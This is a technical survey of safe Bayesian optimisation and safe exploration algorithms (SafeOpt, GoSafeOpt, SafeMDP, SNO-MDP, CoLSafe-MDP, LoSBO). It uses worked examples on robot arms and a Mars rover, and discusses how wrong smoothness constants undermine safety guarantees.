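Suppose the safe settings form two regions separated by unsafe settings, and the seed lies in the first region. SafeOpt will never reach the second region, even if the best setting is there. To certify a setting at distance d, the algorithm needs a margin large enough to certify every setting within that distance. To certify a setting across the gap, it would therefore also have to certify the unsafe settings in the gap, which cannot happen while the intervals are right.

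Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that SafeOpt treats a trial as uninterruptible. With a robot, a computer can monitor the state during the trial and switch to another controller before anything goes wrong. Their GoSafe algorithm first runs SafeOpt in the seed's region. It then learns from which states a known setting could bring the robot back to safety. Finally, it tries settings outside the certified set, with those known settings as backup policies. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, in which the controller has to balance a rod that hangs from a rotating arm.

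GoSafe needs a grid over both the settings and the states, which makes it impractical for a system whose state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes the grid over states. During a safe trial, the robot passes through many states and stays safe after each one. If the next state depends only on the current state and the control input, the same setting will be safe whenever the robot returns to one of those states, however it got there. Every safe trial therefore gives the algorithm a list of states with a backup setting for each, without extra trials.

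When GoSafeOpt tries an uncertified setting, it checks at each measurement whether a backup is still close enough. Let x be the current state, xₛ a recorded state, and l the lower limit on the safety margin of the setting used there. The trial can continue if some recorded state satisfies

l ≥ Lₓ · (distance from x to xₛ + Ξ)

Here Lₓ limits how fast the safety margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. Suppose the state is a robot arm's position, an earlier safe trial stayed at least 0.30 metres from a wall, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.02 metres. The current trial can continue while the arm is within 0.13 metres of a position recorded in the safe trial. Once no recorded state is close enough, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin. This is still safe, because at the previous measurement the arm had enough margin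 to move by another Ξ.

If the trial ends without a switch, the setting is safe and the algorithm explores the region around it as SafeOpt does. If the algorithm had to switch, it records the setting as failed and tries it again only if it later learns a backup that would have let the trial continue.

Crossing the gap requires several assumptions that SafeOpt does not need. The computer must measure the state at regular intervals, and the user must know both Ξ and Lₓ. Sukhija and colleagues say that Ξ can be difficult to estimate. The constraint must also apply to each state separately, as a minimum distance from a wall does. A limit on total energy use would not work, because a trial could use most of the allowance before the switch and the backup could then exceed the limit.

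### Results with a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm tuned three stiffness parameters, each between 0 and 1.2, where 1 was the manufacturer's value. It started from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and did three runs of 50 trials each. The computer measured the arm's state 250 times per second and checked whether a backup was needed 100 times per second.

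Neither GoSafeOpt nor the comparison method, a version of SafeOpt called SafeOptSwarm, had any violations, but GoSafeOpt found a better controller. It raised two of the parameters to 1.2, and the arm followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's values. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the experiment is not direct evidence that the algorithm crossed a gap between such regions on real hardware.

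A simulated task did have two regions. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in the first region and hardly improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best score from a full grid search. On average 99.9% of its trials were safe, or about four violations in 4,000 trials. A joint guarantee applies to whole runs, so as many as four of the 20 runs could have failed. According to Sukhija and colleagues, the violations happened during exploration within a region, not during the search for a new one, and a larger multiplier would prevent them but slow down learning.

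### More parameters, many more settings

SafeOpt computes an interval for every setting in its grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 settings and six give a million. With 100 values per parameter, as in the drone experiment, six would give a trillion. Searching for expanders also takes time, because the algorithm must check which settings each candidate could help certify as safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues shortened this search by checking candidates in order of interval width and stopping at the first expander.

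The algorithm can check whether a setting is safe without the grid, because the GP gives a lower limit for any setting. It needs the grid to choose the next trial and to determine when it has explored everything. The main remedies therefore keep the safety check and give up some certainty about finding the best setting.

SafeOptSwarm replaces the fixed grid with a set of candidate points that adapts during the search. The 2016 paper calls extensions of this kind heuristic, meaning that the proof for the full grid does not cover them. The swarm may miss an expander and leave part of the safe region unexplored. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) keeps SafeOpt's definitions of expanders and possible optima but finds the next setting by solving a series of optimisation problems, so the user doesn't have to choose a grid spacing. However, a numerical solver may stop at a setting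 that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops the expanders as well. Its algorithm uses the GP directly to choose the safe setting whose measurement would give the most information about which settings are safe. It also avoids the Lipschitz constant, but still has to solve a difficult optimisation problem before each trial. Another remedy is to search the parameter space one line at a time. A line with 1,000 points is manageable for any number of parameters, but each search misses all the settings off its line.

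None of these methods removes the need for real trials. Suppose one safe flight shows that all settings within a tenth of each parameter's range, in either direction, are also safe. Covering the whole range then takes 25 flights with two parameters and 15,625 with six. At five seconds per flight, the six-parameter case takes about 22 hours in the air. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that choosing a suitable GP is difficult when there are many parameters. An algorithm can use fewer trials if only a few combinations of parameters affect the result, but the user has to know this in advance or find a safe way to learn it.

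## A rover on unknown terrain: SafeMDP and its successors

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, because the drone begins every flight from the same position. A rover has to drive to each place it measures. Every cell on the way must be safe, and the rover must be able to leave the cell it reaches. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016, explores in a single trajectory without resets, so it adds these conditions to SafeOpt's test for certifying a state.

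SafeMDP needs the same inputs as SafeOpt, with states in place of settings, plus a table f(s, a) that gives the state reached by taking action a in state s.

### Reaching a state and getting back

Even if a state is certified as safe, the agent may be unable to reach it or may get stuck there. SafeMDP therefore keeps a certified set of all states that pass the safety test and a smaller permitted set of states the agent may choose as its next target.

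The reach operator adds to a set X every state that the agent can enter from X with one action:

reach(X) = X ∪ { s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in X and some action a }

The return operator works with a set X of states the agent may pass through and a set Y it wants to get back to. It adds to Y the states of X from which one action leads into Y:

ret(X, Y) = Y ∪ { s in X : f(s, a) is in Y for some action a }

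Applying the operator again to the enlarged set adds the states that need two actions, and so on. If the number of states is finite, the set stops growing after at most that many repetitions. The final set contains every state that has a path of any length to Y through X.

One round of SafeMDP then goes as follows:

1. As in SafeOpt, the algorithm updates the limits l and u for every state, then certifies each state s for which some permitted state s′ satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
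2. It permits a certified state if the agent can enter it with one action from the previous permitted set and can get back to that set through certified states.
3. It looks for expanders among the permitted states.
4. It picks the expander with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest path through certified states, and measures g.

The algorithm stops when no expanders are left or when the widest interval among them is at most ε wide, where ε is the accuracy the user asked for. Step 4 ignores distance, so the rover may cross the whole explored area between two readings.

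### A corridor with and without a way back

Consider a corridor with one cell per metre, a threshold of 0 and an L of 1 per metre. The agent starts in a seed cell whose safety value is between 2.4 and 2.6.

| Cell | Bound from the seed | Certified in round 1? | Permitted in round 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 m | 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 | Yes | No, it is two moves away |
| 3 m | 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 | No | No |

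Another reading in the seed cell would not help certify the 3 m cell, because even the upper limit of 2.6 is too low. Suppose the GP's interval for the 1 m cell is 0.9 to 3.1. That cell is an expander because 3.1 − 2 is above 0, so the agent drives there and takes a reading, which narrows the interval to between 2.1 and 2.3. In round 2, the bound for the 3 m cell is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, so the algorithm certifies it. The algorithm also permits the 2 m cell, which is now one move from the permitted set. It cannot permit the 3 m cell until round 3, because the permitted set grows by only one move per round.

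Now suppose the agent can step down into the 2 m cell but cannot climb back up. From there it can only move to the 3 m cell and back. The 2 m cell is one move away and stays certified, because its safety value is still at least 0.4. But no path leads from it to the seed cell or the 1 m cell, so the return operator excludes it. The agent therefore never enters the 2 m cell or observes what lies beyond it.

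The result changes if a side passage leads from the 3 m cell back to the seed. Once the algorithm has certified the 3 m cell and the passage's cells, the 2 m cell has a path back, so the agent may enter it. The agent does not have to drive the return route first, because it knows f and has a lower limit for every cell along the way.

### The theorem and its proof

Besides the joint safety guarantee, Turchetta and colleagues prove that the exploration is complete. After a finite number of readings, the permitted set contains every state that an algorithm could safely reach if it knew g to within ε, and only states that it could safely reach if it knew g exactly.

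The safety half begins with the induction described earlier. If all the GP intervals contain the true values, every state the algorithm certifies is safe, because it certifies each new state from one that is already safe.

The agent never has to leave the certified set to get to its next target. From any permitted state, a certified path leads back to the previous round's permitted set, from there to the set of the round before that, and eventually to the seed. The reach condition gives a path from the seed to any permitted state, and the seed states are connected to one another by assumption. The agent can therefore get from any permitted state to any other through certified states, if necessary by way of the seed, so a shortest such path always exists.

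The proof does not depend on how many moves the rover makes, so a long drive through certified cells adds no risk as long as f is exact.

Completeness follows from a counting argument. While an expander has an interval wider than ε, the agent keeps measuring, and each reading narrows the intervals. Once they are narrow enough, either the permitted set grows or no more states can be added at that accuracy. Because the number of states is finite, the set can grow only finitely many times. The bound on the number of readings rises with the number of safely reachable states and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it. The bound does not include the rover's travel between readings.

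### The run on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a HiRISE elevation model of an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. They divided the area into 8,400 cells, each 1 metre wide, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre cells. The simulated rover was again the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and, because of the communication delay, drives up to 20 metres before it can get new instructions. The safety threshold corresponded to a slope of 25 degrees, so the rover treated any climb of more than 0.47 metres between neighbouring cells as unsafe, although it could climb 0.58 metres.

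Whether a slope is safe depends on the direction of travel. Turchetta and colleagues therefore gave each move a safety value, equal to the height of the cell the rover left minus the height of the cell it entered. To fit this into the algorithm, they represented each move as an extra state between the two cells and gave that state the value. A drop of 0.7 metres has the value 0.7 on the way down and −0.7 on the way up. The rover can certify the descent as safe but not the climb, which makes the lower cell a trap like the one in the corridor. The map had a large trap of this kind, a crater in one corner that the rover could enter but not leave.

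The experiment departed from the theorem in two ways. The algorithm certified moves directly from the GP intervals and used L only to find expanders. It also fixed β at 2, much smaller than the theorem's value. Each interval extends √β standard deviations on either side of the mean, which here was about 1.4. If the errors were normally distributed, a move that barely passed the test would have about an 8% chance of being unsafe.

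Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and went around the crater. Some cells near the rim were also safe, but the GP would have needed more data to certify them. Turchetta and colleagues compared this run with random exploration and with three versions of the algorithm that each lacked one part.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No return check | Soon reached a cell with no safe path to its next target |
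| No safety threshold | Treated every cell as reachable, crossed the edge of the crater and tried an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

The version without a return check never broke the slope limit but still got stuck, which is good evidence that a safety threshold alone is not enough. The version without expanders kept measuring wherever it was most uncertain, including places where a reading could not show that any new terrain was safe.

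Turchetta and colleagues also mention that, at this grid resolution, they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and good exploration. One can do this by trial and error in a simulation, but the operators of a real rover would have to get the settings right before the first drive.

### Adding a reward: SNO-MDP

SafeMDP's only goal is to map the terrain. A Mars rover also has to do something useful, such as visit places of scientific interest, and it may not know in advance where these are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) treats the reward as a second unknown function with its own GP. As in SafeMDP, every state the agent visits must be at or above the threshold, rather than the agent having a budget for expected cost, as the title might suggest.

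SNO-MDP works in two phases. It first expands the safe region much as SafeMDP does, but also takes readings on the way to each target. It then stops expanding and looks for the policy with the highest reward inside the region. It plans with the upper confidence bound on each cell's reward, which draws the agent to cells whose reward might be high, much as the bonus in R-max does. Separating the phases keeps the planning simple, because the agent can ignore its remaining uncertainty about safety once the region is fixed.

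The safety guarantee covers both phases together. Wachi and Sui also prove that, after a bounded number of steps, the agent's policy earns close to the best reward available in the safely reachable region. Their bound includes the travel time between the most distant states, which the bound for SafeMDP leaves out.

Full exploration can waste a lot of time because the agent may map areas it would never need to visit. Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early, called ES². The agent plans in a hypothetical world biased in favour of leaving the certified region. In this world, every state that might still turn out to be safe counts as safe. Rewards are set to their lower limit in certified states and their upper limit in uncertified ones. If the best policy stays inside the certified region even in this world, further exploration cannot lead to a better policy, and the agent moves on to the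 second phase.

For example, suppose the agent can stay in a certified cell where the reward is at least 0.6 per step, and that rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. Staying there forever is worth at least 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The reward in a neighbouring uncertified cell might be as high as 0.7 per step, which would be worth up to 7, so ES² continues to explore. If the neighbour's reward could be at most 0.5, staying there would be worth at most 5 and the agent could stop exploring.

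A variant called P-ES² also considers how likely the uncertified cell is to be safe. In the agent's planning model, every step in that cell carries a chance of dropping into an imaginary state with no reward. That chance equals the estimated probability that the cell is unsafe. In the example, the neighbour that might give a reward of 0.7 is worth exploring only if its estimated probability of being safe is at least 98%. P-ES² saves even more time but loses the proof of near-optimal reward. Neither test affects safety, because both only decide when to stop expanding.

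Wachi and Sui tested the algorithm on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 25 degrees and a randomly generated reward. The table gives the total reward as a fraction of what an agent would collect if it knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
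| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 method also by Wachi, Sui and others, optimizes reward while exploring but has no proof that it reaches a near-optimal policy. It collected more reward than SNO-MDP did without early stopping, so most of SNO-MDP's practical gain came from the stopping test. SafeMDP scored low, as expected, because it does not optimize reward.

No method took an unsafe action, so the experiment does not show that any of them is safer than the others. Wachi and Sui fixed β at 2, as Turchetta and colleagues had done, and the theorem does not cover that setting either.

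### Replacing the Gaussian process: CoLSafe-MDP

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP both become slow as the agent collects more readings. To compute the GP's estimate, the agent has to invert the matrix K + σ₀²I, which has one row and one column for every reading. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as long.

CoLSafe-MDP, which Murali and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the two phases and the reach and return operators but replaces the GP with a weighted average of nearby readings, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

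ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the reading taken in state sᵢ, and K is a weight that drops to 0 beyond a distance λ. In the simplest case, all readings within that distance have weight 1 and the estimate is their average. The agent stores a few running totals for each cell, and a new reading changes only the totals of cells within λ, so the time per update does not grow with the number of readings.

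With plain averages, the interval around the estimate after n nearby readings extends on each side by

L · λ + (σ / n) · √(1 + n) · √( 2 ln( 2 |S| √(1 + n) / δ ) )

where σ bounds the noise and |S| is the number of states. The second term comes from the noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The first term is there because the average mixes in readings from other cells, whose values may differ by up to L · λ, and no amount of data removes it. Murali and colleagues use an L of 0.08 per cell, a λ of 1 cell, a σ of 0.04 and a δ of 0.05. On a grid of 1,600 cells, the interval then extends 0.35 on each side after one reading, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never get below 0.08.

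This weakens the guarantee on reward. The theorem guarantees a policy within 2β̄ / (1 − c) of the best safe one, where β̄ is the half-width of the interval at which exploration stops and c is the discount factor. In the experiments, β̄ has to be larger than 0.08 and c is 0.99, so the bound is more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is rather loose.

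The safety proof is the same as for SafeMDP, except for the source of the intervals.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, including its early stopping test, on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain. About a sixth of the cells were steeper than the 29-degree limit.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
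| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |

CoLSafe-MDP is clearly faster than the GP method, which agrees with the theory. On random 20 by 20 grids, its computing time also stayed nearly flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while the GP method's rose steeply.

The other rows are harder to interpret. A 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about 1,330 of them were safe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of different safe cells on that map, and the claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states needs checking. The violation by SNO-MDP does not contradict its theorem, because Murali and colleagues ran it with a constant β of 4.1, a multiplier of about 2. They also had to change the 2020 paper's GP settings to reproduce its results.

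The rover in CoLSafe-MDP had no violations, but the algorithm used an L carried over from the random grids. An L of 0.08 per cell means that flat ground must be at least about seven cells from a 29-degree slope. The slope could easily change faster than that at the edge of a crater. If the terrain broke this assumption anywhere, the theorem did not protect the rover there.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more iterations than the GP method because it expands the safe set more cautiously. Every iteration requires the rover to drive. At the speed mentioned earlier, about 15 minutes for 20 metres, driving one metre takes about 45 seconds, several times the computing time that CoLSafe-MDP saved during the whole exploration phase. CoLSafe-MDP would compare better on a slow onboard processor or with thousands of readings, where the GP's computing time, which grows with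 the cube of the number of readings, becomes an obstacle.

### When the rover does not know where a move leads

All three algorithms work with a finite number of states and an exact table of where each action leads. Turchetta and colleagues concede that deterministic moves are not realistic for MDPs in general, but argue that their framework captures uncertainty about the environment through the safety function. This is reasonable when the danger is a slope too steep to climb, but it does not cover a wheel that slips on sand and leaves the rover in the wrong cell.

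Suppose the way back runs through a strip of certified cells one cell wide, and on each move the rover has a 1% chance of slipping sideways out of the strip. After 50 moves, the chance that it has left the certified cells at least once is about 39%. This can happen even if all the GP's intervals are correct, so the δ in the theorem does not include this risk. The reach and return operators also fail, because they check whether an action leads to a particular state, and with random moves an action may lead to any of several.

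Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, instead require a safe set of state-action pairs. The set must be closed, which means that every state an action in it could lead to, however unlikely, also has a safe action in the set. At the edge of a cliff, for example, a rover driving along the edge may slip over it, while a rover driving away from the edge can only slip along it. The set can then include the edge cell paired with driving away, but not with driving along the edge. The rover must also be able to return with probability 1, so it needs a return policy that handles every possible slip rather than a single path.

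An algorithm can check these conditions if it knows the probability of every slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) assumes these probabilities are known and learns only the safety function. It also needs a stronger seed, in which the agent always has an action that is certain not to cause a violation.

Without a table of moves, the agent has to learn f while it explores. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) call the assumption of known moves "quite restrictive" for a robot in an unknown environment. They replace it with a Lipschitz condition on f, so that the same action taken from two nearby states leads to nearby results. If the constant is 1.2 and the robot has seen where an action leads from one position, then the same action taken 0.5 metres away ends within a circle of radius 0.6 metres around that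 result. Each further observation of that action adds a circle, and the true result lies where all the circles overlap. The robot takes an action only if it knows it can return to the seed from every state in the overlap.

This approach counts a state as safe if the robot can recover from it, so there is no separate safety function. Moves are deterministic and the robot observes them exactly, so the guarantee is certain, with no failure probability δ, as long as the Lipschitz constants are right. Bıyık and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated navigation tasks.

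Moves that are both random and unknown are the hardest case, because a finite number of trials can't rule out a rare result. If a move causes a slip once in a thousand tries, an agent that tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the slip, and may conclude that the move is safe. The guarantee of Roderick and colleagues therefore depends on the probability of the rarest possible transition. If every possible slip has a probability of at least 5%, the chance of missing a particular one in 100 trials is at most 0.6%.

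Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) also requires knowledge of which actions resemble each other and how closely. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground and uses what she learns there on a rope between two towers. She must know beforehand that the two ropes behave alike. The agent must also know which actions are immediately dangerous, so it has to learn only which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. Under these assumptions, the safety guarantee covers all steps of a trajectory jointly, however long it is. The tests used two small example problems.

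The finite list of states is a further restriction. It suits a rover that stops after each metre, but the state of a moving vehicle also includes its direction and speed. With 16 directions and 10 speeds, the 8,400 cells of the Mars map would become about 1.3 million states. Speed also makes it harder to guarantee a return, because if a vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, the algorithm must establish that those 10 metres are safe before the vehicle reaches them.

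## How the smoothness constants are chosen, and what happens when they are wrong

The guarantees of SafeOpt and SafeMDP hold only if the user supplies correct smoothness constants (the norm bound B and the Lipschitz constant L) before the first trial. The theorems also prescribe a confidence multiplier, but most experiments have used a small fixed number instead.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tests how often the algorithms become unsafe when the multiplier or the norm bound is too small. Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, uses a statistical model of an unknown function, usually a GP, to decide what to try next.

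### How large the multiplier has to be

SafeMDP's theorem uses nearly the same formula as SafeOpt's. The multiplier is √β, with

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

B bounds the square of the norm. For t = 100, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.6 and its cube is 439, so the second term is about 1.3 million. A moderate B barely changes the total, and the multiplier is about 1,150.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much tighter bound. Their multiplier is

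B + σ √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where B bounds the norm itself and σ describes the size of the noise. If B and σ are both 1 and the other values stay the same, the multiplier is about 6.3. The rover experiment with SafeMDP used a multiplier of only 1.4.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the rover is in a state whose true value is 1 unit above the minimum needed to certify the next state. The rover can certify the next state once its interval extends less than 1 unit below the estimate. After n readings, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1/√n, so the number of readings the rover needs is roughly the square of the multiplier.

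| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Readings before the next state | Joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | SafeMDP's theorem | 1.3 million | Yes, if B and the kernel are right |
| 6.3 | Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound | 40 | Yes, if B and the kernel are right |
| 1.4 | SafeMDP's experiment | 2 | No |

The two multipliers with a guarantee also grow as readings accumulate, so the true numbers would be higher.

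Later work made the multiplier smaller still. The information gain γ is a worst case over all the places the agent might have measured, but Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that depends only on the places it did measure. An earlier study by some of them found that such intervals are rarely much wider than those given by the usual rules of thumb. If the user knows B, the size of the multiplier is therefore no longer a good reason to ignore the theory.

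Practitioners have been slow to adopt valid multipliers. The drone experiments with SafeOpt used a multiplier of 2, GoSafe used 3 and GoSafeOpt used 4. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a valid multiplier. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, still says that most such algorithms use a fixed multiplier, which weakens their guarantees in practice.

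### What a fixed multiplier does to safety

Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb on artificial functions, so they knew the correct constants. They generated 100 random functions of a single setting between 0 and 1, each with a norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise level. They then checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function.

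The intervals failed to hold in 27% of cases. This average is a poor guide to any one function, because the intervals almost always held for some functions and usually failed for others.

An interval can miss the function without causing an unsafe trial, for example if the miss is far above the threshold, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold a little below each function's average value, which made much of the range unsafe. As in the drone experiments, one trial had no effect on the next. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, and all its other inputs were correct or cautious.

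With a multiplier of 2, an average of 4% of runs had a violation. For the worst of the 100 functions, about 29% did (2,862 of 10,000 runs). The worst function is a fair test because the theorem's safety guarantee covers every function that meets its assumptions.

These rates are consistent with SafeOpt's good record on real robots, because even on the worst function a single run has a 71% chance of avoiding any violation. The artificial functions may also be harder than a typical controller-tuning problem.

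### What a wrong norm bound does

Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt with a valid modern multiplier, a version they call Real-β-SafeOpt. They set δ to 0.01, so at most 1% of runs on any function should have a violation. They also tried values of B that were too low and too high. In the table, a final performance of 100% means the algorithm found the best setting, and 0% means its choice was only just safe.

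| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

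With the correct B, the algorithm had no violations. With a B of 2.5, the violation rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the guaranteed maximum of 1%, although the average across functions was 0.9%. The guarantee applies to each function separately, and a user has only one function to optimise.

Choosing a large B as a precaution can keep the algorithm from exploring. Almost a third of the runs never left their starting points even with the exact value of B, and more than two thirds never left with twice that value. A user who doesn't know B to within a factor of a few therefore risks either safety violations or an algorithm that does nothing.

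The kernel can also be wrong. Its length scale sets how far apart two settings can be and still have similar values. When Fiedler and colleagues set it to four times the true value, violations occurred even though they used the same norm they had used to generate the functions. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the promised 1%. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference.

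According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), many studies of safe optimisation keep the GP's settings fixed during a run, partly because wrong settings have led to violations. According to the review, it is also not always clear how to choose these settings for a function that is truly unknown.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

An engineer may know how fast a motor can turn or how much a beam can bend, but a norm bound requires translating such knowledge into a limit on the norm of an unknown function under a particular kernel. Fiedler and colleagues examined the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that makes this translation possible in realistic cases.

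For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that counts rapid fluctuations more heavily than slow ones, so a bumpy function has a larger norm than a smooth one. But an engineer can't tell from this whether the function that links a drone's gains to its performance has a norm of 2 or 20. Other formulas for the norm require the function's exact values, which the user doesn't know.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that a finite number of measurements generally gives only a lower bound on the true function's norm. One can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, but the true function may be much rougher between and beyond the data points.

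In the earlier row of cells, the agent can infer from a value of 1 in its own cell only that the norm is at least 1. If the next cell's value is −1, the norm is at least 4.13, but the agent cannot learn that value until it enters the cell.

The user cannot tune B by trial and error, because the trials that would show B is too small are the ones that violate the safety constraint.

Some newer algorithms, such as the one by Vignola and colleagues, still depend on B. A good prior model leaves less for the GP to learn, which probably lowers the norm, but the user still has to choose a numerical bound for it.

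Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure hard safety. This fits the evidence. The algorithms have tuned real robots successfully, but the stated probability of safety means little if nobody can justify the bound B.

### When the Lipschitz constant is too small

A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret, but a wrong value is just as dangerous. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the lower limit at the agent's position is 2.4, and the user has set L to 1 per metre. The bound for a point 2 metres away is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the algorithm certifies that point as safe. If the true constant is 1.5, the value there could be as low as 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, and the agent may enter an unsafe state. The algorithm certifies everything within 2.4 metres, but only points within 1.6 metres are certain to be safe.

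More readings in the current state do not correct this error. They tighten the lower limit of 2.4, but the error is in how far the algorithm extrapolates from that limit.

### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone: LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety does not depend on B, the kernel or the multiplier. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO) needs a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

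y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, because the noise is never larger than E. The true value at x′ is at most L · d(x, x′) lower, so it is at least h whenever y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. For example, if y is 2.6, E is 0.2, L is 1.5 and h is 0, LoSBO certifies every setting within a distance of 1.6 from x.

If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, so there is no δ. The algorithm uses the GP only to choose which certified setting to test next. The user can therefore set the multiplier to 2, or change it during the run, without affecting safety.

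On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, and only 0.02% of its runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for the valid version of SafeOpt with the correct norm. This is probably because the GP intervals in LoSBO can be optimistic, since a mistake in them can at most waste a trial.

Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best safely reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores some functions badly, though they found none in their experiments. Giving up a proof of performance seems reasonable in exchange for a safety guarantee that the user can understand.

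The comparison favours LoSBO in one respect. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO always had a valid constant, but they also tested SafeOpt with wrong norms and length scales. The results show that errors in the GP do not affect LoSBO's safety, but not how often it would fail with a wrong L.

### Where a Lipschitz constant can come from

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Control engineers have long used known Lipschitz constants and noise limits to model systems from data.

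Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, also rely on a known L, which they consider more intuitive than a norm bound. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, is the forerunner of CoLSafe-MDP. They set L to 1.75 when they used it to tune a seven-joint robot arm. They note that one can also approximate L from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject this for hard safety constraints, because collecting the data safely would already require L.

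Data from the safe region can prove that L is too small but not that it is large enough. If two readings at distance d differ by more than L · d + 2E, then L or E must be too small. If no pair of readings differs by that much, the function may still be steeper than L allows somewhere the agent hasn't been.

This matters for controllers because performance often deteriorates faster as the system gets closer to instability. Suppose a controller parameter a is the factor by which a robot's error shrinks at each time step. If the error starts at 1, the sum of all squared errors is

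1 / (1 − a²)

for any a between 0 and 1, and infinite from 1 upwards. Let a setting be safe if this cost is at most 10. At a = 0.5 the cost is 1.33, and it rises at a rate of 1.8 per unit of a. A user who has tested only nearby settings might consider an L of 2 sufficient. From a = 0.5, with no noise, LoSBO would then certify every setting up to about 4.8, although the robot becomes unstable at 1.

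Just before the cost reaches 10, at a = 0.95, the rate is about 190. With this value for L, LoSBO would be safe, but its first step could be at most 0.05. L has to cover the steepest part of the safe region, so it slows the algorithm everywhere else.

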